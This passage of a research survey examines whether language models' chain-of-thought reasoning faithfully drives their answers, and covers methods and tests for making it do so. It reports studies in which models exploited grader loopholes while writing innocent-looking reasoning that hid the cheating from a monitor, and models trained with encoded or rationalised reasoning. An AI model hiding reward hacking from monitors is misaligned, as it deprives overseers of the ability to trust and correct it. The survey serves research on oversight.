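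This view also explains why a model might not mention an easy clue. If the prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is A, the network can use the clue in a single pass, and writing it down would waste tokens. A clue that takes several steps to decipher has to appear in the text in some form if the model relies on the text to decipher it. METR says that form isn't guaranteed to be intelligible, although it nearly always was in its experiments with current models.

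### Whether the text should be the only route

Many tests of faithfulness check whether the answer depends only on the written reasoning, with no direct influence from the question. A 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that this is the wrong standard. A chain of thought could fail such a test even if it accurately recorded a calculation the network had already done. It could also pass if the answer depended entirely on a code hidden in the text, although the visible argument would then misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

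The essay also argues that the standard is unrealistic, because a difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors, and people don't list them all when they explain themselves.

Its argument that the standard may not even be desirable is more original. Suppose an experimenter asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control only for the last word of the answer. If you say "French", you are right, but by the experimenter's standard you are unfaithful, because your answer doesn't follow from "your" reasoning. Researchers put a model in this position when they insert errors into its reasoning and treat a correct answer as unfaithful.

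This is convincing for questions the model can answer without help. It is less convincing when someone wants to control the model through its reasoning. A supervisor who corrects a line in a model's plan needs the correction to take effect, and a model that ignores false insertions because it relies on its own answer instead might ignore true corrections for the same reason. The comparison with people also sets too low a standard. A loan officer can't list every influence on a decision, but we would still object if the officer left out the influence of the applicant's race.

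The essay makes a further comparison, with methods that try to interpret the network's internal states. Those methods usually approximate the computation they describe, and they suffer from the same trouble with backup routes that Barez and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Researchers treat this as a difficulty and carry on. The essay's author thinks they should be as patient with chains of thought, which are part of the real computation and happen to be in English. (A later note by the author withdraws the essay's account of one of the studies it criticises, but keeps the conclusion.)

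### Where the two views still differ

Both sides accept that the chain of thought matters more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The essay also predicts that models will hide their reasoning if training puts enough pressure on them to.

They disagree more about how much a reader can rely on what a model writes during a hard task. The serial argument applies only to results that the model must carry forward, so other influences can stay unwritten. This hardly matters in the list of shuffles, because an outside influence could change the answer only by producing a wrong line, which a simple program would catch. But if a model writes a ten-page assessment of a loan application, a bias against the applicant could affect which facts it includes, even if every line is true and the conclusion depends on those lines. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on hard tasks, the written reasoning may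 look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But as people give models more authority, some harmful actions will take very little reasoning. A model that already has permission to make payments could approve a fraudulent one in a single pass.

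## Methods that make the answer depend on the written reasoning

A reader often can't tell whether a language model needed its chain of thought to reach an answer, so some researchers try to make the answer depend on it. Their position falls between those described so far. They think written reasoning can meet Rudin's standard if developers constrain how a system gets from the text to the answer, or train the model to keep the two connected.

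### Letting a program compute the answer

The most direct constraint is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, compute the answer from the written reasoning. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a program with comments in English. A tool such as a Python interpreter then ran the program and produced the answer.

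One of their questions concerns a car park that holds 3 cars when 2 more arrive. The model splits it into smaller questions, notes which of them depend on others and where each number comes from, and writes code for each. In simplified form:

```
# 1. How many cars are there at the start? (given)
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (given)
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
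cars_now = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

The interpreter returns 5. If someone changes the 2 to a 4, it has to return 7. In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer doesn't have to follow from the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues show an example from earlier work that ends with the answer 0, although its reasoning never mentions that number.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. If the model had misread "arrive" as "leave", the interpreter would have computed 3 − 2 just as reliably. It would also run the single line `cars_now = 5`, but then the model would have done the sum itself and the program wouldn't explain it. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim that the translation into code is interpretable. Their main version also doesn't force the comments to match the code, so someone who can't read Python has to rely on comments that have no effect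 on the answer.

When a question requires knowledge of the world, the model also has to supply facts before the solver starts. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model gives the densities of pears and water from memory, and the program only compares them. If something in the prompt led the model to give a false density, the program would not show that influence.

*Logic-LM* (2023) passes logic problems to a solver in the same way, and claims that the reasoning is faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Software can check the form of a translation but not easily its meaning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rewarded it whenever the result compiled. A model can earn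 that reward with a theorem that merely asserts "true", which compiles but has nothing to do with the original statement.

In 2023, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, was more accurate with the solver than with ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. The relative gains ranged from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out family relationships. Part of the advantage probably came from interpreters avoiding the arithmetic mistakes that models of the time made, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The method still works only on problems that someone can state formally. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) drops the solver and has the model define the variables, write the problem in symbols and solve it itself. This is easier to apply widely, but the model can again give an answer that doesn't follow from its written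 reasoning.

### Answering the parts separately

Another method keeps the reasoning in English and restricts what the model can see while it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first lists the smaller questions it needs to answer, here the year each band formed. It then answers each one in a fresh context that contains only that question, and gets 1996 and 2004. It can use these answers to write further questions. When it has enough answers, it receives a final prompt containing the original question and all the smaller questions and answers, and chooses yes or no.

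The separate contexts are meant to keep out stray influences. If the user had added "I think the answer is no", that remark would not be in the model's context while it was working out The Shins' dates. To test this, the researchers added a wrong suggestion to every question. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see how often the answer changed. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model from the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

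| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Smaller questions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Smaller questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

In the middle row, putting the reasoning into questions and answers tripled the model's sensitivity to mistakes in the text, but it also made the user's suggestion sway the model more. An answer can therefore depend heavily on reasoning that a hidden influence has already shaped. Separating the contexts removed much of that influence but not all of it, because the model still has the whole prompt when it chooses the smaller questions and when it gives the final answer.

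The isolation also removed useful information. The model sometimes wrote a smaller question that made no sense by itself and then failed to get an answer. It scored 79.7% with a few worked examples but no written reasoning. Ordinary chains of thought added 6.3 points to that score, and the separated version added only 2.1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that training a model to decompose questions would reduce this loss.

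Later researchers did turn from prompts to training, though mostly with different methods.

### Hiding the question

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trains models to write their reasoning and then answer from that text alone, after the software deletes the question. The question can therefore affect the answer only through the text. (A process is Markovian if its next state depends only on its present one.) The text serves the same purpose as the layer of named concepts in a concept bottleneck, except that the model determines what goes in it.

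The model writes a short text t about the question, usually of 50 to 150 tokens. The reward compares how probable that text makes the correct answer y with how probable an untrained copy of the model finds it after writing its own text, t₀:

reward = ln p(y | t) − ln p₀(y | t₀)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 after the trained model's text and 0.2 after the untrained copy's, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A penalty for writing differently from the untrained copy discourages the trained model from using a private code.

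One task was to add fifteen numbers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote the running total after each number and got 98% of the problems right.

To test how hiding the question affects performance, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could see it. Across five tasks, the version without the question averaged 66.6% and the version with it 70.2%. The difference was small on most tasks, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 55.5% without the question and 68.7% with it. All the training cost about $20,000.

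The researchers then damaged the texts, for example by deleting tokens or cutting off the end. On four of the five tasks, the version without the question lost more accuracy. The gap was 25 percentage points on science questions but only 4 or 5 on MMLU and on the school word problems in GSM8K. On the additions, hiding the question made hardly any difference because both versions already depended on the running totals.

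The constraint stops the model from going directly from question to answer, but the model could still settle on an answer while reading the question, write it into its text and read it back later. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the text is enough to produce the answer, not that it mirrors the model's computation. They think such an early decision is unlikely on problems too hard to solve while reading, but fewer problems are that hard for a more capable model.

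They also found that Llama's texts helped other models predict the right answers, including GPT-2. Because GPT-2 is much too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message, this is good evidence against a private code. But GPT-2 could also benefit from a text that simply stated the answer, so the result is not evidence against an early decision.

If the model miscopies a number into its reasoning, hiding the question also prevents it from detecting the mistake at the answering step, because it no longer has the original to compare.

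### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

The remaining methods leave the question visible and change what training rewards. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, February 2026) rewards a chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict how the first model would answer an altered question.

In the main version, the researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. The altered question is the same one without the cue. Training then goes as follows:

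1. The model answers both versions, writing out its reasoning.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly whether the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
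4. Training makes the successful texts more probable and the misleading ones less probable, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

The method penalises reasoning that conceals the professor's influence or reports an influence that wasn't there, but it doesn't penalise the model for following the professor.

In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband had saved for the morning, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b argued that taking the doughnut was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it again answered no, but it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that, although it would normally answer yes, it would adjust its response to the user's opinion.

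On a set of logic questions, the share of swayed answers the simulator could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. A score that combines the two rates rose by 31 to 48 points across four data sets. Asking for honest reasoning was far less effective. A large Qwen model scored 25 points lower than the trained version, even when Hase and Potts described the test in the prompt. Training lowered accuracy on the questions by one or two points. A small replication takes two and a half hours and costs about $6.

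The improvement carried over to new cues of a similar kind, but not much further. For cues against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option. Hase and Potts also tested more general changes to the questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four data sets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these questions.

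The models may therefore have learned to mention a particular kind of remark in the prompt rather than to report influences in general. The test also doesn't show that the answer depends on the admission. The model could settle on "no" as soon as it reads the user's opinion, and only then write the sentence about adjusting its response. The admission would still be true and useful, but deleting it might not change the answer.

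### Rewarding a connection between text and answer

Other training can damage the connection between reasoning and behaviour. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models trained to avoid writing objectionable reasoning may learn to hide it while behaving as before, although experiments differ on how often this happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning more informative, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depends heavily on varied training data that includes instruction-following tasks.

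Anwar and colleagues try to protect the connection between the written reasoning and the answer by rewarding it directly. They use the mutual information I(y; t | x), which measures how much information the text t provides about the answer y beyond what the question x provides. This quantity should be large, whereas Jia and colleagues' measure of completeness, I(x; y | t), swaps the question and the text and should be close to zero.

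To estimate it, they have the model write 16 texts for the same question, each followed by an answer. For one answer y and its own text t, the score is

ln p(y | x, t) − ln [average of p(y | x, tₖ) over all 16 texts]

Suppose there are four texts, and an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after every text, the score would be zero, because the answer would be equally likely whatever the model wrote. Nobody has to label any text as honest or dishonest. Training adds this score, adjusted for length and capped, to the task reward.

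They tested the method on tasks with a deliberate loophole, using Qwen models with 7 billion parameters:

- **Code.** The reward depended on two tests that the model could see, so it could write a program that passed those tests and nothing else.
- **Mathematics.** The grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- **Lean.** The grader checked only that the translation compiled.

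In some runs, a second model also read the reasoning and gave a higher reward when it saw no sign of cheating. Even without this monitor, the mathematics and Lean models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that used the loophole. The monitor increased this concealment. On the code task, cheating declined for about the first 400 training steps, then returned once the model learned to keep it out of its reasoning.

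With the information score added, the code model gave up cheating and the mathematics model never started. The Lean model still cheated, but much less. Another model then rated, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer:

| Reward | Code | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information score | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

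The gain over the monitor alone is large for code and Lean but negligible for mathematics. All nine versions scored above 3.9 out of 4 for how easily a person could follow them, so the misleading texts were as readable as the informative ones.

A high score doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer, since a text that only states the answer also makes it predictable. Anwar and colleagues prove a related limit. The information a text carries about the output includes everything a monitor might need, such as whether the code cheats, but also much that it doesn't need, so training can increase the total without increasing the useful part.

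To test whether a model would exploit the score if it were told about it, they also trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions with and without a description in the prompt of what the grader rewarded. Under the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the texts stated the answer at least twice, compared with 55.1% when the prompt explained that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. A judge model classified only about 1% of texts as deliberate attempts to exploit the grader, and the average information score didn't rise much, so they concluded that current models don't seem to game the measure. The increase in repetition is still a concern, because a model can exploit the grader without saying so.

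It is unclear how much training with the information score lowers accuracy. Under the ordinary prompt, the model trained this way got 81.6% of the science questions right, against 91.4% for one trained on the task reward. When the prompt included a description of the grader, the figure was 90% or more.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Training can also weaken the answer's dependence on the written reasoning before anyone adds a special reward. Many data sets contain questions and good answers but no reasoning, so developers have a model read both and write the steps between them, then train another model on the result. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* points out that developers shape reasoning heavily by fine-tuning on selected texts, even when they don't reward or punish the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

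Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, explain that text written this way makes poor training data because its writer already knew the answer, which the model trained on it will not. Suppose the problem is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12. Someone who knows the answer is 30 can go straight there, while someone who doesn't may first take the third side to be 17, notice that this is impossible and try again. A model trained on the first kind of text learns to write confidently towards a conclusion, which prepares it badly for problems where it must find the conclusion itself.

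The researchers measure the answer's influence on the text in three ways:

- **Shared words.** This is the proportion of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out those already in the question.
- **Influence on the writing.** At each token, they compare the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view. The measure is the average reduction in uncertainty.
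- **Recoverability.** This is the proportion of the uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes. If a model finds the answer surprising by 4 bits per token given the question, and by 1 bit once it has read the reasoning too, the value is 0.75.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of shared words but increased the answer's influence on the writing, because a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that trying to suppress a thought keeps it in mind.

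Their own method has the model write an outline before the reasoning. Each step of the outline has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a summary that leaves out values, so it may include "calculate the ratio" but not the ratio itself. The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. All three measures fell, although the model could see the answer throughout. Models trained on a refined version of these texts scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on texts written under instructions to hide the answer.

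Anwar and colleagues' mutual-information objective rewards texts from which the answer is easy to predict, but Peng and colleagues treat unusually high recoverability as a sign that the answer has leaked into the text. Both can be right, because a good derivation and a leaked answer each make the answer predictable. Predictability therefore can't show whether the reasoning led to the answer or was produced from it.

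Counterfactual simulation training also uses text written with hindsight, because the model writes its admission after the researchers have established that the cue changed its answer. Rewriting worked better here than reinforcement learning alone, scoring 81% on unfamiliar cues against about 67% and training about five times faster. Hindsight may do less harm when a model is learning to disclose an influence than when it is learning how to find an answer.

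### Which requirements each method secures

Barez and colleagues' three requirements separate methods that might otherwise seem to be competing solutions to one problem.

| Method | Causal relevance | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and solver | Guaranteed for the code, not the comments | Not for influences on the translation | Guaranteed for the calculation, not its premises |
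| Separate smaller questions | Increased | Better protection from stray influences, no duty to disclose them | Not secured |
| Hidden question | Guaranteed for whatever the answer takes from the question | Not secured | Encouraged only through correct answers |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Not established | Improved for cues like those in training | Not secured |
| Mutual-information objective | Encouraged | Improved in two of three tests, compared with a monitor alone | Not secured |

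Hiding the question automatically satisfies Jia and colleagues' measure of completeness, because a model that isn't given the question can get nothing more from it. But the text can still leave out what shaped it, such as the teacher's remark in the triangle example. Counterfactual simulation training can bring such a remark into the text without making the answer depend on the text. Nobody has shown that combining the two methods would meet both requirements.

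The methods also differ in whether they protect each answer or only improve the average. The interpreter always runs the code, and software can always delete the question, but a trained tendency has exceptions. After counterfactual simulation training, the simulator still missed about one in eight of the swayed answers to the logic questions, and a person reading the written reasoning for one of them would have no obvious way to tell that it was an exception.

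## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Most language models lack these safeguards, so researchers have to test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. This works best on problems with a right answer, because researchers can easily count how many correct answers become wrong.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

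*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that much later work builds on. Suppose a model works out 5! by writing that it equals 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. The researchers can cut the text after the first line and ask for the answer. If the model still says 120, it didn't need the rest. They can also change the product to 100 and let the model continue. If it then answers 100, it was relying on that line. Finally, they can reword the text, writing "times" for each multiplication sign. If accuracy falls, the exact wording might have carried information that a reader couldn't see.

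The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, five of which are in the table. The last two columns show how often a cut or a mistake changed the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over different places in the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
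| LogiQA (logic from a civil service exam) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 71%, 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. But on the science questions, their changes to the text had almost no effect on the model's answers.

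The researchers reworded only the opening part of each text and let the model write the rest, because the closing sentences nearly always state the answer. Rewording barely changed accuracy on any task, which is evidence against a code hidden in that model's wording.

Smaller models seemed to use their reasoning more. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the written steps mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. These models are now several generations old, but the results suggested that models depend on written steps when they can't solve a problem without them, a hypothesis researchers are still testing.

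### What a gap in accuracy can show

The easiest test is to compare a model's scores with and without reasoning. Here is an invented example with 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Set | Right with reasoning | Right without | Right both ways | Right only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 85 | 75 to 85 | 5 to 15 |
| Hard | 80 | 20 | 0 to 20 | 60 to 80 |

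On the hard set, the model got at least 60 questions right only when it wrote out its reasoning first, so writing helped there. The gap doesn't show which sentences helped or whether the text left out some other influence on the answer. Part of the gain could come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, although filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 far less than written reasoning did.

The small gap on the easy set is harder to interpret, because the model could have answered most of those questions without writing but may still have used what it wrote. Cox and colleagues found a clear case of this in Qwen 2.5 3B, which was 78.8% accurate at spotting anachronisms both with and without reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning for 50 of its correct answers with an ellipsis, five answers changed. When they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 39 changed.

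A gap in accuracy can also be small because gains and losses cancel out. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the reasoning short changed more answers than on any other task except algebra.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and treated frequent agreement as a sign that the reasoning didn't matter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated this with three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). Weak models often picked the same letter regardless of the options, and this habit made them seem to ignore their reasoning. After a correction for the habit, the measure closely followed accuracy (R² of 0.74). This may be because, as in the invented example, a model that is right both ways on at least 75 of 100 questions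 must give the same answer on at least 75, whether or not it uses its reasoning.

### Altering one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the link to difficulty more directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The alteration might be a wrong number or a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

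| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on harder questions. All three sets were harder for Llama than for Gemma, and Llama also followed the errors more often, so the effect seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model. The DeepSeek model, which was trained for reasoning, followed them much less often, and the link with difficulty was less regular.

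The raw comparison is not quite fair, because the word problems received wrong numbers and the other sets mostly received wrong claims. Jia and Mu therefore tried the missing combinations on Gemma. Wrong claims misled it on only 6.5% of the word problems, while wrong numbers misled it on 64.5% of hard multi-step arithmetic problems. Even within MMLU, where the format never varies, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. But difficulty wasn't the only factor, since wrong claims misled Gemma on only 18.6% of the same hard arithmetic problems, presumably because they didn't interfere with the sums.

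Checks by two human annotators weaken the result for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they found that the inserted error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for the word problems, so the ranking of the three stays the same but the gaps between them are smaller.

Words from the inserted error turned up more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the error itself misled the model. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model failed hard problems just because it was interrupted.

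### A right answer after a wrong step

Gemma's 3.9% on school word problems seems to conflict with the experiment by Bao and colleagues, in which corrupted working made GPT-3.5 Turbo fail almost all such problems. The results probably differ because Gemma could correct the error. Only one step was wrong and Gemma went on writing, so it could take the right number from the question again and use it in the next line. Its answer might then depend on the new lines even though it didn't depend on the altered one.

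This makes "bypass" an awkward label. Jia and Mu use it when the model continues correctly without mentioning the error, and "self-correction" when the model points the error out, for example by writing that the number in the problem is 3, not 7. They had another model sort the continuations, and its labels depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of recoveries it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97% of the time, and found more silent bypass than the standard automatic labels did.

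People can reliably tell whether a model mentions an error, but that doesn't show how the model recovered from it. After a silent recovery, the model may have reread the question and redone the step, or it may have already had the answer. Only the second is a hidden route. Wrong answers are easier to interpret, and Jia and Mu base their main claim on them.

Another objection is that the model would not have written the inserted text itself. One of Jia and Mu's insertions reads "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", and they admit that no model writes this spontaneously. A model might react to such a sentence differently than it would to its own. Jia and Mu reply that models in use increasingly receive wrong steps from elsewhere, such as a retrieved document or another agent's output. That is a good reason to run the test, but the test then measures how easily others can mislead a model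 more than how the model uses its own reasoning.

Researchers can reduce the problem. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make the smallest possible edits to each model's own reasoning, and researchers who study models' conduct often let the model write the alternative sentences. Cutting the reasoning short avoids inserting false statements, but the model still has to answer when it would normally have kept reasoning.

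### An answer before the first word

Researchers can also look for an early decision without touching the text. In the experiment behind the Mbappé example, Cox and colleagues used five small models and four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the network's internal state at the colon. They averaged the states that came before "yes" answers, did the same for "no" answers, and took the difference:

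w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no"

The result is a detector, called a probe, that consists of a direction in the space of internal states. A new question scores higher the more closely its state points in that direction. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by reversing the reasoning |
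|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that models work out those answers while they write. That fits Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on this task rose from 65% to 90% with reasoning. It fits Gemma 2 2B less well, because that model scored 62% with or without reasoning. The probe may have done poorly on it only because its answers were not much better than guesses.

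They pushed the state towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of w at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, so general damage doesn't explain the whole effect. Much of the written reasoning was still damaged, though. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a judge model found that 108 had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 40 had true premises and a conclusion that contradicted them. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

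Cases like the limes show that the push could change the answer without going through the argument. However, the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote the answer, so they may have biased that final word directly rather than altered an earlier decision.

The same method largely failed on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe was less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models reach their answers mostly in the written reasoning, though the steering method may not suit such models. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues did flip reasoning models' decisions about using a tool, in 7% to 79% of cases.

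### An early guess and a settled answer

Even a strong early signal doesn't show that the model's answer is fixed. On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it changes when the text strongly supports a different answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning models' full chains of thought. They found that the models typically made several temporary guesses before settling, often within a single step, on an answer that later steps didn't change. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The steps before that point may matter a great deal even when the model has a guess at the start.

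Sometimes a model settles on its answer almost immediately. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a problem about which of five runners was fastest on average. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the right answer a probability of 97% after its first step, then correctly calculated the runners' speeds in the next ten steps. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right option for a physics question a probability of at least 89% throughout, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, so the answer can't have come from that calculation.

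Another difficulty is that a probe reading the network partway through its reasoning may detect the word the model is about to write rather than a decision. A model that is weighing several candidates is always about to name one of them, and its internal state has to prepare for that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the states just before Qwen3.5 4B named a wrong candidate in an artificial puzzle. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time. The other identified the final answer only 22% of the time, when guessing would have scored 19%.

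This did not hold when Qwen3 8B answered MMLU questions in its thinking mode, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, questions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say which made the difference. Their objection is weaker against Cox and colleagues, who probed the model before it wrote any reasoning, when it is not usually about to name its answer.

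### Internal concepts in common

It is also possible to compare what happens inside a model when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this for five open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. At the point where the model gives its answer, they recorded which features were active in both cases. They then removed those shared features during the direct answer and measured how far its probability fell:

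Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared features removed)

Removing the features active both with and without reasoning usually had a large effect on the answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases in the top half for overlap had a 54% chance of being in the top half for effect, compared with 50% by chance.

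Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning, which is more questionable. They kept only questions where the model gave the same answer both ways, and a model that bypassed its written steps might well use the same concepts each time. For Qwen3 8B, Δp averaged 0.92 on ARC Easy and 0.17 on school word problems, yet Lanham and colleagues found that tampering with the reasoning mattered least on ARC Easy. Part of the gap between the two scores arises because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, and a model is less sure of a word problem it must answer at once. Δp shows which concepts support the answer, but not whether the written steps do.

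### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how their model really reasoned, so they couldn't check their tests against the truth. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately training faults into a model. They trained versions of OLMo 3 7B on three types of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates. A comparable model solved these puzzles less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it.

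| What the model learned to do | Fault | Test that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning for an answer given in the prompt | Rationalising | Remove the reasoning |
| Write its reasoning in a fixed code of substitute words | Encoding | Reword the reasoning |
| Write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, then answer correctly | Padding | Swap in irrelevant reasoning |

Each test compares the probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For removal, with p as the probability after the original reasoning and p′ as the probability without it, the score is

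(ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′)

A score near zero means the reasoning made no difference, and a score near 1 means the answer became very unlikely without it. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still gives a score of 0.83, so the formula can make a small change in a confident answer look like heavy dependence. It is safer to compare scores between versions of one model, as Liu and colleagues did, than to treat a score as a measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

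All three tests detected the fault they were designed for, but how well they worked varied during training. The rewording test gave its clearest signal early in training, and that signal later faded on one of the puzzles. The coding and padding models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some scores. Removing or swapping the reasoning may disturb some models simply because they have never had to answer that way.

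The rationalising model was probably the easiest to catch, because its prompt stated the answer. After the researchers removed the reasoning, the model could still copy the answer from the prompt. A model that had reached its own conclusion internally would be harder to catch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such checks remain tied to the tasks and faults that researchers construct for them.

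### Where the evidence agrees

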